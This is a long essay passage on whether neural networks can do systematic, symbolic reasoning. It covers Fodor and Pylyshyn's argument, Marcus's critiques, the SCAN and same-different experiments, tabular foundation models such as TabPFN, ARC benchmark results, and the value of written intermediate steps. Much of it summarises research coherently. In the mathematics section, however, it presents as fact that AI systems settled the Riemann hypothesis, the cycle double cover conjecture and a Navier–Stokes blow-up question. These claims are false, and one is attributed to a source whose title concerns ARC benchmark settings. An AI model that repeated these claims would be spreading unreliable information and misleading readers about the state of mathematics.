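Parity is an artificial problem, and most of what people do with symbols is more like understanding a sentence. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of system for that kind of task too. Their argument was roughly as follows.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
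2. This is a regular fact about minds and not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it holds.
3. It would hold if thoughts consisted of symbols that keep their meaning from one thought to the next, and if mental processes worked on the arrangement of the symbols.
4. Nothing about a neural network guarantees this. One could just as easily build a network that represents the first thought and not the second.
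5. Neural networks therefore don't explain the mind. If a network did turn out to implement a system of symbols, the symbols would be doing the explaining.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, describe two common replies. One denies the first premise, at least in its strict form, since people may not be as rule-like as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. The other disputes the fourth by pointing to networks with more sophisticated architectures. Decades of experiments settled little. According to *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), networks failed to generalise to new pairs of familiar items in some experiments, while networks trained on language behaved systematically in others.

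The fourth premise matters most for this topic, and it is a claim about architecture. A network that became systematic through training would not refute it, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from the design. That may be a fair demand on a theory of the mind, but it is much less compelling as a prediction about what deep learning can do, since a bias learned from the training data works just as well as one built into the architecture.

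### Marcus and the number 15

The psychologist Gary Marcus used the argument to criticize deep learning as engineering. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published in January 2018, lists ten concerns, including the amount of data networks need, their trouble with hierarchical sentences and their inability to learn a concept from a definition. By contrast, people who are told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 know at once whether they have one.

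The paper centres on a 1997 experiment in which Marcus trained small fully connected networks to output whatever number they received, so that 12 gives 12. The numbers were in binary, with one unit per digit, and all the training numbers were even. The networks correctly reproduced even numbers they hadn't seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. They typically output 14 when given 15, for example.

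The training numbers were all even, so they ended in 0 in binary and the last input unit was always off. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the input unit it comes from, so the weights from that unit never changed. The last output unit learned to output 0 every time. Given 15, or 1111, the network therefore outputs 1110, which is 14.

Marcus took this to show that networks can interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. However, the training data fit "repeat the number" and "repeat the number but end it in 0" equally well. People prefer the first rule and this network learned the second, which is a difference in inductive bias. If every digit passed through the same weights, the network would learn the first rule instead, because it would apply the copying it learned on the first three digits to the fourth. Marcus acknowledges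 that convolution solves one class of such problems, those in which an object moves to a new position, but argues that the solution isn't general.

Marcus wrote that deep learning was valuable for perceptual classification but "often far less satisfactory" in "richer cognitive domains". His explanation for this contrast is mostly different from the matching explanation. He points to perception's plentiful labelled data, fixed set of categories and test cases that closely resemble the training cases. If those are the reasons, the contrast should shrink wherever someone finds a way to make new cases resemble the training data, even if the data have no sensory structure.

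### Learning to jump

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a benchmark that tests systematicity in modern networks. The learner translates simple commands into sequences of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP (turn left, then jump). A grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands, and each has exactly one correct translation.

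The researchers tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, training each five times in every experiment. The experiments differed in which commands the researchers held back for testing.

| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", learned only on its own | 90.3% |
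| All combinations with "jump", learned only on its own | 1.2% |

The first row is a success, and it didn't require training on most of the commands. One network trained on only 4% of them translated about 93% of the rest. The last row is the failure Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted. The network was trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and it could translate "jump", but it could not translate "jump twice".

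"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, appears in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK), while JUMP appeared in only one command. Accuracy improved gradually as examples were added. With 8 different combinations containing "jump" in the training set, accuracy on the others was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. A learner that had the rule would have needed none of these combinations. Even with "turn left", where the overall result was good, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

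Stopping too early only partly explained the best network's errors on longer commands. When the researchers told it how many actions to produce, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

*Jump to better conclusions* argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation, and proposes the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement from a network that handles word order separately from word meanings. Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks generalised better on SCAN than recurrent ones, which is the most surprising of these results if you think of convolution as a bias for pictures. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' errors were still unsystematic.

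### Practice with many small languages

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni obtained systematic behaviour from a standard transformer by changing how they trained it. In ordinary training, "jump" means the same thing in every example, so a network can memorise its uses. Lake and Baroni instead trained a small transformer on 100,000 tiny languages, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each language, the network received up to 14 worked examples and then had to translate new phrases. Memorising a word's meaning was useless, because the word would mean something else in the next language. The only strategy that worked in every language was to infer the meanings from the examples and combine them by rule. This is called **meta-learning**, because the network learns how to learn a kind of task.

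The test used a language of made-up words that neither the networks nor the 25 human volunteers had seen before. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. People gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of the trained networks got every item right when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it scored 82.4% and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. The researchers had deliberately included human-like errors in its training, so the similar mistakes are less remarkable than its systematic use of the rules.

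Practice on SCAN was simpler, keeping the original grammar but repeatedly swapping the meanings of words. The architecture was the same in both columns.

| SCAN test | Ordinary training | Practice with changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations with "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| New combinations with "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| New combinations with "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |

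This is very like data augmentation in vision, because in both cases someone identified a symmetry in the task and put it into the data. Here, a network trained on swapped meanings learns that the rule for "twice" doesn't depend on the verb before it. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* similarly describes meta-learning as giving a network a strong inductive bias for new tasks, comparable to a prior belief about which tasks are likely.

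The network's bias extended only to the kinds of generalisation it had practised. It got every item wrong on commands that needed longer sequences of actions, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method doesn't handle unpractised forms of generalisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore still maintain that systematicity doesn't follow from the architecture. But the result badly damages the idea that networks can't be systematic because symbols lack sensory structure, since the symbols had no more sensory structure in 2023 than in 2017.

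### Same or different

Judging whether two shapes are identical requires applying an abstract rule to a visual input. The relation can hold between any two shapes, so knowing about particular shapes isn't enough. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) found that such problems can quickly exceed what feedforward networks can represent. In follow-up work, Kim, Ricci and Serre found no transfer of the relation to new objects, even after hundreds of thousands of training examples. Newborn ducklings, by comparison, can learn the concept of sameness from a single example.

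Convolution does little to help a network compare two shapes. A shared filter can detect a shape wherever it appears, but it doesn't compare its outputs at different locations. A network that stored a template for every pair would need 10,000 templates for 100 shapes, and would have none for a pair that included a new shape.

A network can easily represent the comparison itself. Suppose each item is a list of numbers, and a and b are the two items' numbers at a given position. For each position, one unit computes a − b and another computes b − a, and both replace negative results with zero. If the items are (2, 5) and (2, 3), the units output 0, 0, 2 and 0. For any two items, all the units output zero only when the items are identical. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) trained networks with a single hidden layer on pairs of random vectors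 and tested them on vectors absent from training. The networks could learn equality even by this strict test.

Later work succeeded with images too. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some suitably pre-trained transformers applied the same-different relation almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image after being fine-tuned on same-different pairs. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) found that CNN architectures that generalise poorly after ordinary training succeed after meta-learning, the kind of training that solved most of SCAN.

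These experiments undermine the fifth premise with the opposite kind of evidence. The networks failed even though their inputs were pictures, which have all the structure that convolution exploits. The difficulty depended on what the researchers asked about the pictures and how they trained the networks.

### Why decision trees led on tables

Tables are the cleanest test, because swapping two columns changes nothing and no small patterns recur in different places. A bank, for example, might use a table of each customer's age, income and number of late payments to predict who will default. For about twenty years the best predictors for such data were large collections of **decision trees**. A tree makes a prediction by working through a series of questions about single columns, such as "Is the customer under 25?" or "Were there more than two late payments?" In a boosted collection, each new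 tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree-based models and neural networks on 45 datasets, most of them with training sets cut to 10,000 rows. They tried about 400 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and the tree-based models performed better at every tuning budget. They then identified three causes by altering the data and measuring how the gap changed.

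The researchers smoothed the training labels so that similar rows got similar labels. The trees became much less accurate, but the neural networks' accuracy hardly changed, apparently because they had not been learning the sharp irregularities. This agrees with the spectral bias that Rahaman and colleagues described. Trees have no such bias, because their predictions change abruptly at each split.

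Many columns in real tables are of little use for predicting the answer. Removing up to half of them barely affected boosted trees, which can avoid splitting on useless columns. The removal narrowed the gap between the trees and the MLP-like networks, while adding columns of random numbers widened it.

Rotating the input features doesn't change how well an MLP learns. This same property makes MLPs need more photographs than CNNs, and it hurts them on tables because each column has its own meaning. If the rule is "under 25", a decision tree needs one split. After a rotation that mixes age with income, the boundary becomes diagonal, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of many splits. When Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated their tables, the ranking reversed and the neural networks beat the trees.

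The reversal parallels the experiment in which scrambling the pixels removed a CNN's lead over MLPs. Both show that a learner can lose its advantage when researchers destroy the structure its bias assumes. In 2022, then, results on tables supported the matching explanation quite well, including its fifth premise, since deep networks lacked a bias for tables and performed worse than competing methods.

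Scarce data and poor transfer between datasets could, however, explain part of the trees' lead. Training sets of 10,000 rows are small by the standards of vision, and Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, note that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular site for sharing tables, have fewer rows than that. What a network learns from one set of photographs can also help with another, since a network trained to recognize cats can reuse its edge detectors on birds. This kind of transfer is harder between tables, where the number 25 may be an age in one and a temperature in the next.

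### A bias learned from invented tables

Hollmann and colleagues introduced TabPFN, a transformer that learned to handle tables by training on about 100 million artificial ones. To generate a table, a program first draws a random diagram of causes and effects. For example, A might influence B, and B and C together might influence D. The program picks a random function for each arrow, feeds in random noise and calculates the values for each row. It then selects some of the quantities as columns and one as the label to predict. In this example, B and C might be the columns and D the label, with A hidden.

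During training, the transformer receives invented tables with some of the labels missing and has to predict them. When a user later gives it a real table with labels for some rows, it predicts the other labels in one pass, with its weights fixed. The trained transformer is therefore itself a learning method, and its inductive bias is whatever made it good at predicting labels in the invented tables.

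The design addresses all three causes that Grinsztajn and colleagues found. Some of the random functions are decision trees or have sharp steps, so the network trains on irregular rules. Some diagrams fall into unconnected pieces, which produces useless columns. The network also keeps a separate representation for every cell, so it doesn't start by mixing columns together as an MLP does. Changing the order of the rows or columns doesn't matter to the architecture, and this symmetry plays a role similar to that of shift equivariance for photographs.

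TabPFN outperformed every rival across 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. Hollmann and colleagues scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On the classification tasks, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, in 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree system, averaged 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. TabPFN could match CatBoost's default accuracy with half as many training rows, and adding useless columns barely affected its performance. It also did best on the benchmark where trees had led in 2022. Its developers still recommended trees for larger tables and for predicting numerical values that vary very irregularly.

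Progress since then has been fast. *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking updated by its organisers, initially found that such **tabular foundation models** excelled on smaller datasets. By 2026, *TabICLv2* reported that they had "dethroned" boosted trees. In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* reported first place among 89 methods on TabArena's 51 datasets. Every method in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models. TabPFN-3.5 accepts tables with up to a million rows.

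There are exceptions on BeyondArena, a harder set of 142 datasets that includes tasks such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data or for a later year. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 led overall, but that carefully tuned groups of MLPs were still best on those two kinds of task and on large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables with up to 100,000 rows. MLPs are also neural networks, so these results don't restore the old lead of trees. The evidence for trees is stronger on hospital records. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* argues that older methods do as well on such data, and in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) a standard system of boosted trees scored 0.819 on a set of intensive-care records, against 0.792 for TabPFN-3.

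An experiment in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that the useful bias comes from the invented data. It started from TabICLv2 and improved the program that invents the tables, for instance by using a richer set of random functions. That change alone raised the score on numerical prediction by 228 points on Elo, the rating system used in chess, where such a lead corresponds to winning about 79% of the time. With changes to the network as well, the total gain was 336 points, so about two thirds of it came from better invented data.

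Depth seems to matter less for tables than for photographs. A version of TabPFN-3 with half of its 24 layers scored 0.841 on a diabetes dataset and 0.789 on the intensive-care records, compared with 0.842 and 0.792 for the full network. This fits the matching explanation if most tables contain no deep hierarchy of parts. Depth is the only respect in which results on tables from 2026 still support that explanation, though large networks for other kinds of data may also have more layers than they need.

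### Biases for higher-level cognition

One possible response is to look for biases that suit reasoning as well as convolution suits images. Goyal and Bengio (2020) propose several in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. They propose that people reason about a small number of high-level variables, usually nameable ones, and that each variable depends directly on only a few others. Many of these dependencies are causal. When the world changes, usually only one or two of the variables change, even if the raw input changes completely. For example, switching off a lamp alters every pixel in a photograph of a room, although only one fact about the room has changed. Goyal and Bengio suggest dividing networks into modules that each handle one mechanism and communicate through a narrow channel. The other modules would then remain usable when one mechanism changes, and old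 modules could be combined in new ways.

According to the proposal, deep learning was weaker at reasoning because it lacked biases that researchers could supply. Later results support that general point. TabPFN's practice tables come from the kind of sparse causal diagram that Goyal and Bengio describe. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) credits this training with giving the network causal inductive biases that carry over to real data.

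They were less successful in predicting where the biases would be found. Neither TabPFN nor the network that mastered "jump" has separate modules for separate mechanisms. Both are fairly ordinary transformers that acquired most of their useful biases by training on many artificial problems. Somebody still had to know what those problems should be like. For SCAN it was enough to know that verbs are interchangeable, and for tables that columns tend to share causes. It is much harder to write a program that generates good practice problems when nobody knows in advance what form the rules will take.

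## Abstract puzzles and mathematics: does the contrast with perception still hold?

Practice on artificial problems helped networks with SCAN and with tables because the people who designed the practice knew roughly what the real problems would be like. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test meant to rule out this kind of preparation. It became a standard example of something that people can do and deep learning can't.

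### A new rule for every puzzle

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to four, with each grid up to 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to drop coloured cells to the bottom of the grid, or to complete half a pattern by reflecting it. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though solvers normally get two attempts. The original collection, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles, each with its own rule.

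In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. His ARC benchmark instead tests how well a system learns something new from very little experience, given only basic knowledge of objects, counting and geometry.

In a 2017 essay, *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet had already given a more specific reason for doubting deep learning. A network is a chain of continuous transformations, so it generalises well to inputs that resemble its training examples. That suits photographs, but even sorting a list is very hard to learn this way, and an ARC rule is more like a short computer program than a smooth curve. This argument is close to the contrast reading, which holds that the biases of deep networks suit perception better than symbolic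 reasoning.

The ARC Prize competition started in 2024 and was meant to test whether human-level AI needs new ideas. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

### Solving the puzzles as pictures

Most AI systems receive ARC grids as text, in rows of digits. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated them as images. They trained a ViT with only 18 million weights to turn one image into another, using no photographs or text as training data.

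The network places each grid on a larger canvas of 64 by 64 pixels and cuts the canvas into patches of 2 by 2. A cell can be only one of ten colours, but a patch of four pixels can have 10,000 colour combinations, which makes memorising harder. During training, the grid appears at random positions and sizes, so the network learns to ignore both. The network also receives a learned vector for each puzzle that identifies the rule to apply.

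A new puzzle has no such vector yet, so the network trains for about 70 more seconds on the puzzle's own examples. This is called **test-time training**. Because each puzzle has only two to four example pairs, Hu and colleagues made 50 variants of it by flipping it, rotating it and swapping its colours. The network then predicted an answer for each of 510 shifted and resized copies of the test grid and submitted the two most common answers.

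To measure what the visual assumptions contributed, the researchers started from a plain transformer and added them one after another.

| Network | Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Positions numbered in a single line, one-pixel patches | 26.8% |
| Two-dimensional positions | 43.0% |
| 2 by 2 patches | 45.4% |
| Random shifts | 48.3% |
| Random sizes | 54.5% |

Together the assumptions added 27.7 points and doubled the score. The best comparable network also trained from scratch on ARC was TRM, a small recurrent model, which scored 44.6%. Combining several networks raised the vision system's score to 60.4%, while the average person scored 60.2% in an earlier study. The comparison with people favours the system, which had trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids.

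The individual steps in the table are less informative than the total. Two-dimensional positions seem to add 16 points, but when Hu and colleagues removed them from the finished network, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, to 51.0%. The patches, shifts and changes of size evidently provide much of the same information.

The training data mattered nearly as much as the visual assumptions. For each training puzzle, the researchers added 1,000 new pairs from RE-ARC, a set of programs that generate more examples of the same rule. Without these pairs, the network scored 31.5%. So "trained only on ARC data" is true in a loose sense, because someone had to understand all 400 rules to write the programs.

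More built-in locality didn't help either. Hu and colleagues tried a U-Net, a largely convolutional network. It scored 47.5%, while the ViT, at about the same size, scored 54.5%.

### How visual are the puzzles?

One could take this as a success for the matching explanation in a field where it wasn't supposed to apply. Assumptions borrowed from photographs doubled a network's accuracy on a test of abstract reasoning, as the data-saving reading would predict if the puzzles have visual structure. Many of them do, since reflection, symmetry and gravity are spatial, and neighbouring cells often belong to the same object. But this means ARC-AGI-1 isn't a clean test of the contrast reading, because its inputs have some of the structure that symbolic problems are supposed to lack.

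Part of the system is not visual, though. Swapping the colours assumes they are arbitrary labels, which is false of photographs, where a banana's yellow helps identify it. The colour swap is closer to what Lake and Baroni did when they swapped the meanings of verbs.

The results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025, also suggest that visual assumptions are of limited help. The single vision network scored 8.3%, the combined system 11.1% and TRM 7.8%, so the single network's lead over TRM shrank from ten points on ARC-AGI-1 to half a point. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports similar scores, 44% on the first set and 7% on the second, for a small transformer that reads the grids as sequences, though with spatial position codes. With scores this low, a small lead could easily be noise, and Hu and colleagues had trained their network only on ARC-AGI-1. Still, if the puzzles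 were simply a vision problem, we would expect a vision network to keep more of its lead.

*RoSeViT* (Liu and Shang, 2026) argues that the puzzles are more about finding a rule than completing a picture. Liu and Shang noticed that the ordinary ViT often drew plausible objects but didn't apply the same rule to all of them. Their version adds a few "controller" tokens that collect information about the rule and pass it to every part of the grid. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 54.5% to 56.6%, while an ordinary ViT enlarged to the same number of weights scored 53.6%. A combined system reached 62.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 13.5% on ARC-AGI-2. These modest gains came from an assumption about rules, while the visual part of the system stayed the same.

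Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, separated the two parts of the task more directly. They asked general-purpose models to state the rule first and then apply it, and presented the grids as either images or text. The percentages are the share of puzzles solved.

| Model | State the rule from text | State the rule from images | Apply the rule to text | Apply the rule to images |
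|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.25% | 38.75% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Images helped the models a little in finding the rule but hurt them a lot in applying it, probably because they often couldn't reliably identify a particular cell in a picture of a 20 by 20 grid. So the puzzles are partly perceptual, at least for these models, but solving them also takes an exactness that has little to do with seeing.

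### Where the scores stand

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) put the best commercial model at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models above 90%, and the leading models all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

A third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running the test. In the Standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

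| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% (set-up presumed) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The earlier GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

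Smaller systems have improved too. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, about three times the score of Hu and colleagues' combined system, with a network of about the same size.

### Parity, one bit at a time

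The large models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, which fails to learn parity from questions and answers alone. The biggest change is that they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and parity illustrates why this helps.

Suppose the string is 1011. Instead of answering "odd" at once, the network writes down the running result after each bit:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
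|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result so far | odd | odd | even | odd |

Each entry depends only on the previous result and the next bit. A 0 leaves the result the same, and a 1 switches it. There are four cases to learn, whereas a 30-bit string has about a billion possible values. Every 30-bit training string also contains 30 examples of the same small rule. The earlier limit on the signal available to gradient descent, G²/2^d, was tiny for d = 30, but for d = 2 it is G²/4, which is no obstacle.

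The steps also help when the answer depends on only an unknown subset of the bits. The running result switches at a 1 in that subset and stays the same at a 1 outside it, so a single string with a 1 in a given position shows whether that position is in the subset. With ten random strings, there is a 97% chance that all 30 positions have a 1 in at least one string.

Errors accumulate when a network writes out its steps. A network that gets each step right 99% of the time gets every step of a 30-step solution right only 74% of the time. It also needs to learn from examples that include the steps, and the internet has plenty of worked solutions to school exercises but far fewer to research problems.

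### Rewards, search and proof checkers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduces the need for worked examples. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and its answer is hard to guess. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a billion attempts, so there is nothing to reward. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in 24. This is probably why the method works so well on models that have already learned from a great deal of text.

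Search helps once training is over. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry in which several copies of a language model each write a program to express the puzzle's rule and test it against the puzzle's example grids. A program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. The entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, on limited hardware and without internet access. It also used reinforcement learning, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

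Mathematics has an even better check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a model completes a 100-step proof correctly 37% of the time, five independent attempts have a 90% chance of including a correct one, and the checker can identify it. When errors accumulate, more computation is needed, but the result is still reliable.

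The results in mathematics are extraordinary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with checkable answers. And AI systems have gone well beyond problems whose answers somebody already knew:

- GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. The conjecture, from the 1970s, concerns networks of points and lines in which every line lies on some loop. It says that one can always choose loops so that each line belongs to exactly two of them. The edges of a cube are an easy case, because each edge borders exactly two of the six faces.
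- OpenAI used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
- The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Faisal mentions both this proof and the Navier–Stokes result.

None of these problems has anything like the local structure of a photograph, and a single wrong step invalidates a proof.

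### Can these models see?

If current models are better at proofs than at simple visual tasks, the old contrast has reversed. *EasyARC* (Unsal and Akkus, 2025) provided some evidence for this. It found that leading multimodal models, which accept both images and text, scored near 0% on ARC puzzles presented only as images.

They then made much simpler puzzles, such as counting the coloured cells in a grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, and the other models all scored below 20%. Every model failed the harder counting puzzles, which required counting the cells in the largest connected group. Unsal and Akkus suggest that Claude had something like a blurry view of the images, which captured their general features but missed the details. Another model, QVQ-72B-Preview, typically transcribed the grids into text and then reasoned about the text.

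But these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their failures can't show what current models are able to see. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show this either, because the models normally receive the games' screens as text, not as images.

Even in 2025, the failures were little evidence about deep learning's ability to process images in general. Hu and colleagues' network solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on a canvas of pixels, with a tiny fraction of the multimodal models' weights, although it received exact colour codes and had trained on such grids. The weakness seems to have come from how multimodal models were trained or how they took in images. Still, if deep learning is supposed to be especially good at perception, it is surprising that a model can count cells in a list but not in a picture.

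### What is left of the contrast

Deep learning today no longer shows a contrast between success at perception and failure at abstract reasoning. Systems built on neural networks solve new abstract puzzles about as well as people do, and they have proved theorems that no person had proved. This can be expensive, and GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter. But the best vision networks have also needed enormous amounts of data and computation, so the expense doesn't restore the contrast.

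A more serious objection is that the networks don't succeed on their own. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the model's success vindicates people, Marcus included, who had long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Astra's behavior gives this view some support. While playing, it wrote itself notes in a compact algebra, such as "retract10 to2", to keep track of the state of a game and plan its moves. With access to a programming environment, it also built maze solvers and other search tools. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the symbols explain its success.

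I think this objection is right about symbols and wrong about what follows.

 

Astra learned to produce the notation rather than having it built in, and in the Standard set-up it had no outside program to interpret the notes. If a network can learn to write and use symbols this well, their lack of sensory structure was not what held deep learning back. Marcus adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, which is a fair caution about Astra but doesn't show that the contrast with perception still holds.

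A defender of the contrast could claim only that it holds for a single pass through a network, with no written steps. Parity supports this narrower claim, and so does the gap between test set-ups. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% when the official set-up discarded its reasoning after each action, and that OpenAI roughly tripled its own scores by keeping the reasoning and condensing old context. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and the Provider Adapter switched on is some evidence against the claim, though a game takes many moves and therefore many passes through the network.

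The narrower claim is probably true, but it is no longer about perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' network failed in the same way on pictures of sloping lines. Such problems are hard because they need many exact steps and, unlike in recognising a cat, there is no credit for getting only some of them right.

The remaining possibility is that language and proofs have a learnable structure of their own. Sentences are built from phrases, and each line of a proof usually depends on only a few earlier ones. Sclocchi and colleagues found similar signs of hierarchy in text and photographs by measuring the structure of the data directly instead of inferring it from a network's success. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for proofs. Without one, the claim that deep learning succeeds at mathematics because mathematics has the right structure risks being true by definition, which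 was always the danger with the fifth premise.
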